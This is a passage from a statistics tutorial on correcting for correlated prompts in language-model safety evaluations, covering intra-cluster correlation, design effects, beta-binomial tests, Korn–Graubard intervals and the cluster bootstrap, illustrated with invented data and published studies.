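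*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* simulated experiments in which a treatment had no effect on average but a different effect in each cluster. Tests that ignored this variation gave false positives in about 20% to 50% of cases, depending on how much the effect varied and how many observations each cluster had.

### Estimating ρ by analysis of variance

The standard way to estimate ρ is to compare how much scores vary between domains and within them. For the between-domain mean square, take the squared distance of each domain's share from the overall 0.62, add these up, multiply by the 20 probes per domain and divide by the number of domains minus one. For the invented data that is

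MSB = 20 × 0.421 / 9 = 0.936

The within-domain mean square adds up the squared distances of individual scores from their own domain's share. For yes/no scores this is 20 times the sum of p_c(1 − p_c), which was 1.935 in the previous section, and the divisor is the number of probes minus the number of domains:

MSW = 20 × 1.935 / 190 = 0.204

If all the answers were independent with one common rate, both would estimate p(1 − p) and would be about equal. Here the first is 4.6 times the second. The estimate of ρ is

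ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW) = 0.732 / 4.806 = 0.15

The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.152, or about 3.9, so a nominal 5% test would give false positives about 32% of the time.

We can check this by counting pairs. In these data, two probes from the same domain disagree 40.7% of the time, and two from different domains disagree 48.1% of the time. The same-domain rate is about 15% lower, and when domains are of equal size, this relative difference is exactly the analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ.

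Ten domains give only a rough estimate of ρ. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that estimates are often very imprecise when there are few clusters. For the invented data, the usual 95% interval for ρ, which assumes roughly normal scores, runs from about 0.05 to 0.42. The design effect, which determines the size of the correction, could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 9, and the false-positive rate from 17% to 51%.

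Pooling an experiment's two conditions can also distort the estimate of ρ. *Who Gets Named* compared groups of prompts in different languages, with each prompt in only one group. Pooling the groups counts the difference between them as variation between prompts, which inflates ρ most when the real effect is large. For one comparison of languages, the design effect was 5.35 with pooling and 3.83 when calculated within each group.

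For yes/no scores, the intra-cluster correlation that software reports may be on the log-odds scale rather than the ordinary proportion scale. This "latent" correlation comes from a logistic mixed model, which estimates domain differences in log-odds. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives its formula as σ²/(σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance between clusters on the log-odds scale and π is about 3.14. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found that latent correlations for clinical events were much larger than those on the proportion scale.

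The design effect formula requires the correlation on the proportion scale, which is lower than the latent correlation, especially for rare behaviours. A latent correlation of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.04 on the proportion scale if the behaviour occurs half the time, but only about 0.004 if it occurs 2% of the time. Using the latent figure for a rare harmful behaviour would therefore correct far too much.

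ρ also depends on how the questions are grouped. When Kotawala sorted the MMLU-Pro questions into 14 random groups, ρ was about zero, as it should be. Sorting them into four levels of difficulty gave a median ρ of 0.019 and a maximum of 0.19. But he measured difficulty by how often the same models answered correctly, which in itself makes the results within each group somewhat more alike. Grouping by subject is safer because subjects don't depend on the models' answers.

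Readers can seldom estimate ρ for a published result, because they need at least the count for each domain. Kaur (2026) reviewed nine safety disclosures for leading AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and found none that reported how the answers depended on one another. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for instance, lists 4 problem cases among 328 prompts. The company sampled five answers per prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers, so readers cannot work out their rate or their correlation.

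### Unequal domains and negative correlations

When domains differ in size, many researchers put the average size into the formula. Anglin calls this a reasonable approximation, and it is if the sizes are similar. The derivation by Gabler and colleagues shows that the correct value for a simple average of all probes is a weighted one, in which large domains count for more:

m* = Σ m_c² / n

where m_c is the number of probes in domain c. If five domains have 10 probes and five have 30, the average size is 20 but m* is 25. At a ρ of 0.15 the design effect is 4.6 instead of 3.85. With nine domains of 10 probes and one of 110, the average is still 20, but m* is 65 and the design effect is 10.6. Most of the evidence then comes from a single domain.

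Averaging the ten domain shares, so that each domain counts equally, would cut the variance in that last case by more than half. It would also change what the result means if the behaviour is more common in the large domain, so the researcher should choose between the two averages before seeing the answers.

ρ can be negative if it is defined as a correlation rather than as a share of variance. Suppose an evaluator words half of the 20 probes in each domain so that "yes" shows the behaviour and the other half so that "no" does. A model that answers "yes" to everything would score exactly 10 out of 20 in every domain. Because the domain totals would not vary, ρ would be −1/19, the lowest possible value for domains of 20. The design effect would be zero, and the binomial test would be too cautious. A milder version of this may explain GPT-4.1-mini's narrow interval in the housing-scam study.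 That interval implies a design effect of about 0.73 and a ρ of about −0.02.

More often, a negative estimate is noise. If the true ρ is zero, the estimate falls below zero about half the time. Two of Kotawala's nine comparisons had slightly negative estimates, and he set both to zero. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* also sets negative estimates to zero, for outcomes in newborn babies. This is a sensible precaution unless the design gives a reason to expect unusually similar domain totals, as reversed wording does.

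### The clustered standard error

An analyst can also skip ρ altogether and calculate the uncertainty directly from the domain totals. Social scientists have long used this clustered standard error, and Miller brought it into language-model evaluation. If s_ic is the score on probe i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall average, then

SE_clustered = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

The inner sum is the amount by which a cluster's total differs from what the overall average would predict. In the invented data, the first domain has 19 "yes" answers where 12.4 would be average, a difference of 6.6, and the last has 5, a difference of −7.4. The ten squared differences add up to 168.4. The square root of that, divided by 200, is 0.065, compared with 0.034 for the ordinary formula. (The 0.068 in the previous section includes a standard adjustment for having only ten domains.)

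Squaring the sum of a domain's deviations produces the square of each deviation and the products of all pairs within the domain. The squares alone give the ordinary standard error. If scores within a domain tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. The formula therefore does not assume that ρ is the same in every domain, that the domains are equally large or that the correlation is positive.

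Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect for each benchmark, and the formula above gives the false-positive rate.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | False positives at a nominal 5% |
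|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 52% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 7–8% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 30% |

DROP's 9,622 questions are only as informative as about 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H is also a reading test, but it has only three or four questions per passage and its implied ρ is about 0.09, so ignoring the clusters does little harm. For MGSM the implied ρ is about 0.28, so success on a problem in one language only partly predicts success on the same problem in another. Miller concluded that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which ignores clustering, probably gave confidence intervals that were too narrow for reading tests.

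The same formula works for comparing two models if each s_ic is the difference between their scores on a probe. It is reliable with hundreds of clusters, as in these three benchmarks, but its estimate tends to be too small with only ten.

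## Tests that replace the number of probes with an effective sample size

Once an analyst has a value for ρ, the simplest correction is to divide the number of probes by the design effect and run an ordinary test with this smaller, effective sample size. This needs no special software, and readers can apply it to a published total if the paper reports ρ and the size of the domains. But the method treats an estimate of ρ as exact, and it fails when no answer shows the behaviour, which is a common result in safety testing.

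### From 200 probes to 51

For the invented data, ρ is 0.152 and the design effect is 3.89. The remaining steps are

Effective sample size = 200 / 3.89 = 51.4

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 51.4) = 1.72

Here z is the number of standard errors between the result and the null value, and 0.25 is the variance of a single score when the null rate is 50%. With all 200 probes, z would be 3.39 and the two-sided p-value about 0.0007. (The exact binomial test gave 0.0009; the difference comes from the normal approximation.) With 51.4 effective probes, the p-value is 0.085, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

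### Variants of the correction

An analyst can also keep the original sample size and divide the z statistic by the square root of the design effect. This gives the same result, 3.39 / 1.97 = 1.72.

The Rao–Scott adjustment extends the idea to tables of counts, which researchers often use to compare groups with a chi-squared test. Clustering inflates the chi-squared statistic, so J. N. K. Rao and A. J. Scott proposed dividing it by a design effect. For a single yes/no comparison, the statistic is the square of z, so the invented data give 11.52 / 3.89 = 2.96 and the same p-value as before, 0.085. In a larger table, the design effect may differ from one comparison to another. The simple version of the adjustment then divides by an average design effect, and a more careful version also reduces the degrees of freedom. The documentation for *svyciprop*, an R function for proportions from survey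 data, cites Rao and Scott's 1984 paper on such tables.

A third option is to put rescaled counts into the exact binomial test. With an effective sample size of 51.37 and 62% "yes" answers, the rescaled "yes" count is 31.85, but the binomial formula needs whole numbers. Rounding to 32 out of 51 gives a p-value of 0.092, while rounding to 31 out of 51 gives 0.16. Analysts can avoid rounding by using the beta function, which matches the binomial tail probabilities for whole numbers and also accepts fractions. The p-value is then 0.11.

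The beta-binomial model does not use an effective sample size at all. It assumes that each domain has its own "yes" rate, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the average rate is μ and s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability of k "yes" answers among the m probes in a domain is

P(k) = C(m, k) × B(k + μs, m − k + (1 − μ)s) / B(μs, (1 − μ)s)

where B is the beta function. The variance of a domain's share is the binomial variance times the familiar 1 + (m − 1)ρ, but the model also specifies the probability of every possible count. To test whether μ is one half, the analyst fits the model twice, once with μ free and once with μ fixed at one half, and compares how well the two versions fit. On the invented data, the free version estimates μ at 62% and ρ at 0.14. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 2.94, and the chi-squared distribution with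 one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.087.

| Test on the invented data | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| Ordinary z-test, 200 probes | 0.0007 |
| z-test with effective sample size, or Rao–Scott | 0.085 |
| Beta-binomial likelihood-ratio test | 0.087 |
| Exact binomial test, 32 out of 51 | 0.092 |
| Exact binomial test, 31.85 out of 51.37 | 0.11 |

Whether to correct for the correlation matters much more here than which of these corrections to use. The choice between them matters more when the behaviour is rare or the probes are strongly correlated.

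*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) compared binomial and beta-binomial models on strongly correlated data. Seven language models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the main part of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements had an effective sample size between 1.07 and 1.81. More repeats would have added little, because the effective sample size per answer cannot exceed 1/ρ.

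They then estimated how often each model accepted a wrong answer without using the human labels, and checked the estimates against those labels. The binomial model's 95% intervals missed the correct value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. On the main part of the benchmark, the beta-binomial intervals contained the correct value in 19 of 21 combinations, but they were about 12 times as wide.

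The beta-binomial model was less reliable in simulations with very high correlation. With ten judgements per answer, its 95% intervals for the total error rate contained the true value 95% of the time when ρ was 0.25, but only 56% of the time when ρ was 0.75. Part of the problem is that the model must also infer which answers are correct in this task, which isn't necessary when only counting "yes" answers.

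### How far off ρ can be with ten domains

The p-value of 0.085 is imprecise because it depends on an uncertain estimate of ρ. The 95% interval for ρ in the invented data is roughly 0.05 to 0.42. Across that interval, the effective sample size falls from 100 to 22 and the p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.26.

A single domain can also change the conclusion. If the researcher had left out the tenth domain, where only 5 of 20 answers were "yes", the overall rate would be 66%, ρ would be 0.10 and the corrected p-value would be 0.012. Without the first domain, the rate would be 58% and the p-value 0.20.

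The z-test ignores this uncertainty. If domain rates are roughly normally distributed, a nominal 5% test with ten domains gives false positives about 8% of the time, even after the correction. Using Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom mostly fixes this and raises the p-value from 0.085 to 0.12.

*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out when this US government agency may publish a percentage. Its staff must review any survey estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom, because the estimated variance is then too imprecise, with a relative standard error of 50% or more. For ten domains the relative standard error is about 47%, so the invented study only just avoids a review on this ground. Kotawala similarly warns about the estimates of ρ for MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects.

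A more stable estimate of ρ helps. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, simulated surveys that sample whole clusters from several parts of a population. They compared the usual variance estimate with one that assumes the same ρ in every part. That assumption is unrealistically simple, but the added stability outweighed any bias. An evaluator could similarly estimate one ρ for several related behaviours in the same domains.

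Borrowing a value of ρ from a different question is riskier. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), a study of how clustering affects estimated thresholds, 1,000 rows of document data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median, but about 621 for the 95th percentile. The effective sample size therefore depends on what the analyst is estimating as well as on the data. A ρ from a behaviour that occurs half the time may be quite wrong for one that occurs in 1% of answers.

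### Comparing two groups of prompts

*Who Gets Named*, mentioned earlier, shows how the correction works in a comparison. It asked four language models with web search to recommend an estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker, and recorded whether each answer named a person. Each of the 120 prompts has 20 answers, five from each model, and the overall design effect is 5.90.

Some differences are large enough to remain significant after the correction. Models named a person in 35.4% of answers about estate agents and 9.1% of those about insurance brokers. The chi-squared statistic is 159.3, and after dividing it by a design effect of 5.41, the p-value is still about 0.00000006.

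The effect of language is less certain. Nine English prompts have exact translations into Lithuanian or Estonian. Models named a person in 66 of 180 answers to the English versions and 28 of 180 answers to the translations. Fisher's exact test, which treats all 360 answers as independent, gives a p-value of 0.0000073. Correcting for a design effect of 6.49 raises the p-value to 0.074. The difference of 21 percentage points may well be real, but nine pairs of prompts are too few to establish it.

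Pooling the two groups, as the previous section explained, makes the design effect too large. Suppose ten English prompts each produce a name 60% of the time and ten translated prompts each produce it 20% of the time. The prompts within each language don't differ, so ρ is zero and no correction is necessary. If an analyst pools all 20 prompts, their rates have a mean of 40% and a variance of 0.04, which gives a ρ of 0.04 / 0.24 = 0.17. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect would be 4.2 instead of 1.

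*Who Gets Named* therefore calculates a design effect within each group and averages the design effects, weighted by group size. In one Vilnius comparison, models named someone on a list of 939 professionals in 50 of 240 answers in English and 6 of 180 in Lithuanian. The within-group design effect gives a p-value of 0.0076, while the pooled one would have given about 0.024.

Even within one study, a single design effect may not suit every group. In *Who Gets Named*, the design effect was 2.31 for prompts about Poland and 8.86 for prompts about the Baltic states, where answers to the same prompt were much more alike. Using the overall value of 5.90 for both would correct too much for Poland and too little for the Baltic states.

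### The dispute over exact intervals

The Clopper–Pearson confidence interval matches the exact binomial test. A 95% interval includes every rate that the test would not reject with 2.5% in each tail. For 124 out of 200, it runs from 55% to 69%. Statisticians disagree about whether an effective sample size may replace the 200.

Kaur says an effective sample size may not be used in a Clopper–Pearson interval, because the interval applies to a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is a ratio of variances that usually isn't a whole number. Fifty-one independent probes would have the same variance as the 200 correlated ones, but not the same probabilities for each count. Kaur's template for safety reports therefore requires both a Clopper–Pearson interval for the actual counts and an interval that models the correlation. The second can come from a beta-binomial model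 or from generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for correlated answers. *The Exceedance Design Effect* likewise warns that an effective sample size matches variances only approximately and can't replace the sample size in a guarantee of coverage.

Survey statisticians have made this substitution for decades. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) addresses rare outcomes in health surveys, such as HIV infection. Standard survey intervals assume a roughly normal distribution, which fits small counts poorly. In a limited set of simulations, the paper's modified binomial interval contained the true proportion more reliably than three alternatives.

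Their method, usually called the Korn–Graubard interval, starts from the clustered standard error. For the invented data this is 0.068, so

Effective sample size = 0.62 × 0.38 / 0.068² ≈ 50

It then shrinks this figure to allow for error in the variance estimate. The factor is the squared ratio of two t values, one for 199 degrees of freedom and one for nine:

(1.97 / 2.26)² = 0.76

That leaves an effective sample size of about 38, with 23.7 "yes" answers. The Clopper–Pearson formula, using the beta function to handle fractional counts, gives an interval from 45% to 77%.

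This is the method in the standards that Parker and colleagues describe. The standards also require the agency to withhold a percentage if the effective sample size is below 30 or the interval is at least 30 points wide. The invented result has an interval 32 points wide, so the agency would withhold it. Software does not always use this method by default. According to SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the procedure reports Wald limits, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, unless the user chooses another type. Parker and colleagues note that Wald limits perform poorly for proportions and can fall below zero.

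The Wilson, or score, interval contains every rate that a z-test would not reject. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends it to surveys by replacing n with the effective sample size, which gives 48% to 74% for the invented data. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, called intervals of this kind ad hoc and proposed an alternative.

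Kaur is right that the result is no longer exact. A Clopper–Pearson interval for independent trials contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee is lost when an effective sample size replaces the number of trials. The CDC, the US public health agency, calls the Korn–Graubard approach "generally conservative" in its reports, but only the original interval is guaranteed to be conservative. In simulations by Franco and colleagues, all the intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, contained the true proportion too rarely when samples were clustered and the analyst used the simple variance estimate.

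The same simulations support Graubard and Korn on the practical question. The shortfall came mainly from error in the estimated effective sample size, not from using fractional counts in a binomial formula. A beta-binomial model must also estimate ρ, so it has much the same problem with ten domains. The unmodified interval is worse than either. Its range of 55% to 69% excludes 50% only because it ignores the correlation, and readers who see it first in a report may not read further.

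A Korn–Graubard interval is therefore a reasonable choice for a moderately common behaviour, provided the report doesn't describe it as exact. Short (2019) still saw room for improvement with small samples, and *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion* proposes another interval for that case.

An evaluator who wants an exact interval can instead use the prompt, not the answer, as the unit. Kaur does this with the 4 problem cases among 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card. If the prompts are independent, the share of prompts that cause a problem has an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and this interval doesn't estimate the share of answers that are harmful.

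### When no answer shows the behaviour

Safety evaluators often look for behaviour that they hope never to find. If N independent answers contain no harmful ones, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

or about 3/N. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a study of tools that detect machine-written text, uses the formula to show that 2,995 documents without a false alarm are necessary to put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It adds that the formula can fail if documents share an author or come from related prompts.

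The usual correction can't be computed when there are no harmful answers, because every domain has a rate of zero and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The evaluator still needs to allow for correlation, because it makes a clean result more likely. If harmful answers are concentrated in a few families of related prompts, a small sample of families can easily miss them.

Kaur gives the size of the correction for a plausible case. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. Kaur calls putting this figure into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial model. The two approaches give noticeably different answers for 500 prompts in 20 families of 25:

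| ρ | Chance of no harmful answers if the true rate is 1% (beta-binomial) | Upper bound after a clean result (beta-binomial) | Upper bound from effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 82% | 14% | 14% |

At a ρ of 0.1, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would pass the test about 8% of the time, rather than less than 1%. The effective sample size exaggerates the problem, because it describes the variance of the count. Five harmful answers in a family add much more to the variance than one does, but one is enough to prevent a clean result. The chance of a clean result from 25 related prompts is about the same as from 12 independent ones, while the design effect implies seven.

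The beta-binomial figures depend on the assumed shape of the distribution as well as on ρ. Suppose 9% of families have a harmful-answer rate of about 11% and the rest have a rate of zero. The overall rate is still 1% and ρ is 0.1, but the chance of a clean result is 16% instead of 8%. A clean result gives no information about which shape is right.

The official rule for surveys is least helpful in this case. Because the effective sample size is undefined, Parker and colleagues tell analysts to use the actual sample size, which amounts to assuming that ρ is zero, but they require a statistician to review the result before publication. Franco and colleagues set aside samples with an estimated variance of zero in their simulations, so their results offer no guidance here.

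*Who Gets Named* had this problem with its list of professionals. None of the 600 answers about Poland named anyone on the list, and the paper reports the standard upper bound of about 0.5%. But the answers came from only 30 prompts. The design effect for this outcome across all four markets is 6.06, which would make the 600 answers equivalent to 99 independent ones and raise the bound to about 3%. The zero count is also weak evidence of how often models name people, because a different detection method found a name in 31% of the same answers.

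Testing several models on the same prompts can have a similar effect. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into engineering models and revises them until a checker finds no errors. The system succeeded in all 604 combinations of prompt and language model, and the paper concludes with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. There were four language models, with 151 combinations each. If all four received the same prompts, and any prompt that made one fail would make the others fail too, the effective sample size would be 151 and the bound would be 2.0%.

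Templates can make the gap far larger. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a system that judges the urgency of medical complaints written in Kinyarwanda. By an exact binomial calculation, 368 error-free test cases would show that the system labels critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. Bayizere calls such minimums "a floor on a floor" because the calculation ignores correlation. Software generated all 17,942 rows of the actual test set from nine sentences. If the system treats every version of a sentence alike, its error rate could be as high as 34% even with a perfect score.

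Evaluators who find no harmful answers can still give a valid upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. They can estimate ρ from a related behaviour that does occur, or from a less safe model on the same prompts, and show how the bound changes over a range of values of ρ. They can also count families instead of prompts. If all 20 families are clean, the upper bound is 14% on the share of families in which at least one of the 25 prompts would produce a harmful answer. The overall rate of harmful answers can't be higher than that share, so 14% is also an upper bound on the overall rate for any correlation within families, provided the families are independent draws. Lowering the bound to 1% would require 299 clean families with no harmful answers in any family.

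## The domain-block bootstrap, step by step

An effective sample size summarizes all the correlation in a data set with one number, ρ, which ten domains can estimate only roughly. The domain-block bootstrap, which statisticians mostly call the cluster bootstrap, does not use ρ. It imitates repeating the study by repeatedly drawing a new set of domains from those the researcher already has, and measures how much the result varies between draws.

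### The algorithm

For a study with G domains, the steps are:

1. Draw G domains at random with replacement, so that some may come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every probe of each drawn domain, with its original score. A domain drawn twice contributes all its probes twice.
3. Calculate the "yes" rate in this resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times, typically between 1,000 and 20,000.
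5. Take the standard deviation of the B rates as the standard error, and the range from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile as a 95% interval.

With the invented data, one draw might pick domains 8, 10, 3, 6, 10, 1, 8, 4, 9 and 6. Together they give 109 "yes" answers out of 200, or 54.5%. Domains 6, 8 and 10 appear twice, while 2, 5 and 7 are missing. A typical resample leaves out three or four of the ten domains, so the spread of the "yes" rates shows how much the result depends on which domains the researcher chose. Over many resamples, the rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the middle 95% of them run from about 49% to 75%, a range that just includes 50%.

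Drawing single probes instead of domains would wrongly treat the probes as independent, as the binomial test does. Each resample would be 200 independent draws from a pool of 124 "yes" and 76 "no" answers. The standard error would be √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or 0.034, and the p-value about 0.0005. This calculation doesn't use the domain labels, so the result would be the same if every domain had a "yes" rate of 62%. Similarly, Liu and Peng (2019) note in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* that drawing speech-recognition utterances one by one breaks up the dependence between them and usually makes the intervals too narrow.

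### The link to the clustered standard error

For a simple average over domains of equal size, the bootstrap standard error has an exact formula. Each draw picks one domain's share p_c at random, and the variance of that pick is the average squared distance of the shares from their mean p̄. Averaging G independent draws divides the variance by G, so

SE_bootstrap = (1/G) × √( Σ_c (p_c − p̄)² )

The ten squared distances add up to 0.421, which gives √0.421/10 = 0.065. This is the clustered standard error from the section on false positives, written in shares instead of totals, but without the factor √(G/(G − 1)). For ten domains the factor is 1.05, and including it raises the standard error to 0.068. It corrects for the shares being, on average, slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 100 domains it makes almost no difference.

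In this simple case, thousands of resamples only approximate a number you can calculate by hand. The bootstrap is more useful when the result isn't an average, or when the normal distribution fits its tails poorly.

### Three p-values from the same resamples

In a paper, "bootstrap p-value" may refer to any of three calculations. Below, p̂ is the observed rate of 0.62 and p* is the rate in a resample.

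The percentile version counts the resamples that reach or pass the null value and doubles their share. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, a study of statistics calculated for each turn of a conversation, uses the formula

p = 2(b + 1)/(B + 1)

where b is the number of such resamples and the result can't exceed 1. Adding one to each count prevents a p-value of zero. In the invented data, 50% is 1.85 bootstrap standard errors below 62%, so the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.064. The resamples themselves give about 0.07, because some land on exactly 100 "yes" answers and count towards b. This version is easy to explain, since it is below 0.05 when the 95% percentile interval excludes the null value. But its resamples vary around 62%. They don't show what would happen if the true rate were 50%.

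A recentred version deals with that objection. It subtracts p̂ from every p*, so the differences vary around zero as they would under the null hypothesis, and counts how many are at least as large as the observed difference of 0.12 in either direction. *Fast and direct nonparametric procedures in the L-moment homogeneity test* (2016) cites a 1991 rule by Hall and Wilson that a bootstrap test should reflect the null hypothesis even if that hypothesis is false. *Bootstrapping not under the null?* (Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) proves that with recentring, the analyst can resample the original data and the false-positive rate will still approach the intended level as the number of independent observations (here, domains) grows.

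Derumigny and colleagues also prove that the test fails without recentring. Suppose an analyst compares the distance of each p* from 0.50 with the observed distance of 0.12. The resamples centre on 0.62, so about half of them are at least that far from 0.50, and the p-value is about 0.52. If the model had said "yes" to 90% of probes, the p-value would still be close to one half. The power of this test falls to zero as the data grow.

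The percentile and recentred p-values are both about 0.07 here because the resampled rates are almost symmetric around 62%. They can differ when a few domains account for most of the behaviour. In that case neither is reliable, because both assume the estimate would vary in the same way if the true rate equalled the null value.

The studentised version divides each difference by a standard error calculated afresh from the same resample:

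t* = (p* − p̂)/SE*

The studentised version then counts how often t* is at least as far from zero as the observed value, 0.12/0.068 = 1.75. For the invented data, the p-value is roughly 0.11, about the same as from Student's t distribution. It is higher than the other two p-values because some resamples happen to contain domains with similar results, which makes their standard errors small and t* large. In this way the test allows for the original standard error being an estimate itself. The studentised version is the best default for an ordinary average because the distribution of t* depends less on unknown features of the population, and the test's error generally shrinks faster as domains are added.

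The bootstrap can go wrong if a domain is drawn twice and both copies keep the same label, because software will treat them as one large domain. Their combined deviation is twice that of one copy, so squaring it gives four times the original square, whereas two separately labelled copies would add up to only twice the original square. The resample's standard error is then too large and the p-value too small. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, avoids this by giving every drawn item a new label.

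The same study shows how the studentised version can become unstable. It had 20 items with 84 answers each and estimated two effects by logistic regression. For refusals, the usual regression formula gave a p-value of 0.050 and the studentised bootstrap gave 0.062. For harmful answers, the formula gave 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18. The effect for harmful answers had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples, which implies a percentile p-value of about 0.01. But a few resamples contained almost no variation in harmful answers, and their standard errors were erratic. The study therefore relies on the 0.025. This instability is a good reason to distrust the 0.18, but it doesn't make the formula reliable with 20 items and a rare outcome. A paper should report all the p-values when reasonable methods give a range from 0.01 to 0.18, because the evidence is unsettled.

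The number of resamples also limits how small a p-value can be. With B = 2,000, the minimum in Schessl's formula is about 0.001. Schessl ran 113 tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries and requires a p-value below 0.0005 for a single discovery. The analysis could therefore report either no discoveries or at least three. In simulated studies with exactly one real association, it detected that association in 1 of 87 cases. Running 19,999 resamples lowers the minimum p-value to 0.0001, which makes a single discovery possible.

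### Resampling domains, probes or both

*Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) recommends choosing what to resample based on how the data were collected. If researchers picked schools at random and observed every student in them, they should redraw schools. If the schools were fixed and the students were a random sample, they should redraw students within each school. A two-stage bootstrap redraws schools, then students within each drawn school. On the invented data, these choices give very different answers.

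| What the analyst redraws | Standard error | Two-sided p (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| Single probes, ignoring domains | 0.034 | 0.0005 |
| Probes within each of the ten domains | 0.031 | 0.0001 |
| Whole domains | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Domains, then probes within them | 0.072 | 0.095 |

Redrawing probes within fixed domains reproduces the standard error of 0.031, which applies only to claims about these ten domains. For a claim about domains in general, redrawing whole domains is enough, even though the probes are a sample too. The ten observed shares differ partly because each comes from only 20 probes, so redrawing whole domains already includes that variation. Two-stage resampling, which also redraws probes within each drawn domain, adds it again.

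Two-stage resampling still did better in part of Anglin's text-classifier simulation. With 20 people and about 30 texts per person, its intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for intervals from resampling whole people. With about three texts per person, the two-stage intervals were too wide.

The double counting explains both results. At the ρ of 0.1 in this simulation, the second stage widens intervals by roughly 10% with 30 texts per person and by over 20% with three. With 20 people, intervals from resampling whole people are about 10% too narrow, because they omit the small-sample factor and don't use a t distribution. The two errors therefore roughly cancelled with 30 texts per person. They may not cancel with other numbers of people or texts, so it is safer to resample whole clusters and correct for their small number directly.

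The second stage does more harm when the statistic measures similarity within clusters. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) points out that this stage can pick the same observation twice, and the two copies always agree. This inflates the estimated correlation, especially in small clusters, so the paper recommends resampling only the clusters.

Some recent language-model studies use two stages anyway. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), on whether agreement between answers is a sign of accuracy, resamples 53 top-level groups and then the cases within each. The groups share the same cases, and the paper acknowledges that its method does not fully account for this. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how models learn to choose between two names, first resamples sentence templates and then items within them. Some of its experiments have only three templates,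 so there are only ten possible combinations to draw, and on average one resample in nine repeats a single template three times. The paper therefore also reports intervals that resample items only, which are steadier but don't show how results would vary with other templates.

### When no domain shows the behaviour

If none of the original answers is harmful, none of the resampled answers will be either, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. Anglin corrects for extreme rates by adding an artificial person with one success and one failure before resampling. This improved the intervals in her simulations, where average accuracy was 90%.

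This adjustment helps much less when a safety test finds no failures. In the earlier example of 20 clean families of 25 prompts, the adjusted interval's upper limit would be about 0.7%, far below the 14% bound from counting families. The artificial family has only two probes, so drawing it a few times barely changes the overall rate.

### Unequal domains, shared draws and other statistics

When domains differ in size, the number of probes varies between resamples. The analyst should divide by the number in the resample, not the original number:

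p* = Σ_c w_c y_c / Σ_c w_c m_c

Here w_c is the number of times domain c was drawn, y_c is its number of "yes" answers and m_c is its number of probes. Suppose nine domains have 10 probes each and one has 110. About 35% of resamples miss the large domain and contain only 100 probes. Dividing their "yes" counts by the original 200 instead of 100 would wrongly halve the "yes" rate.

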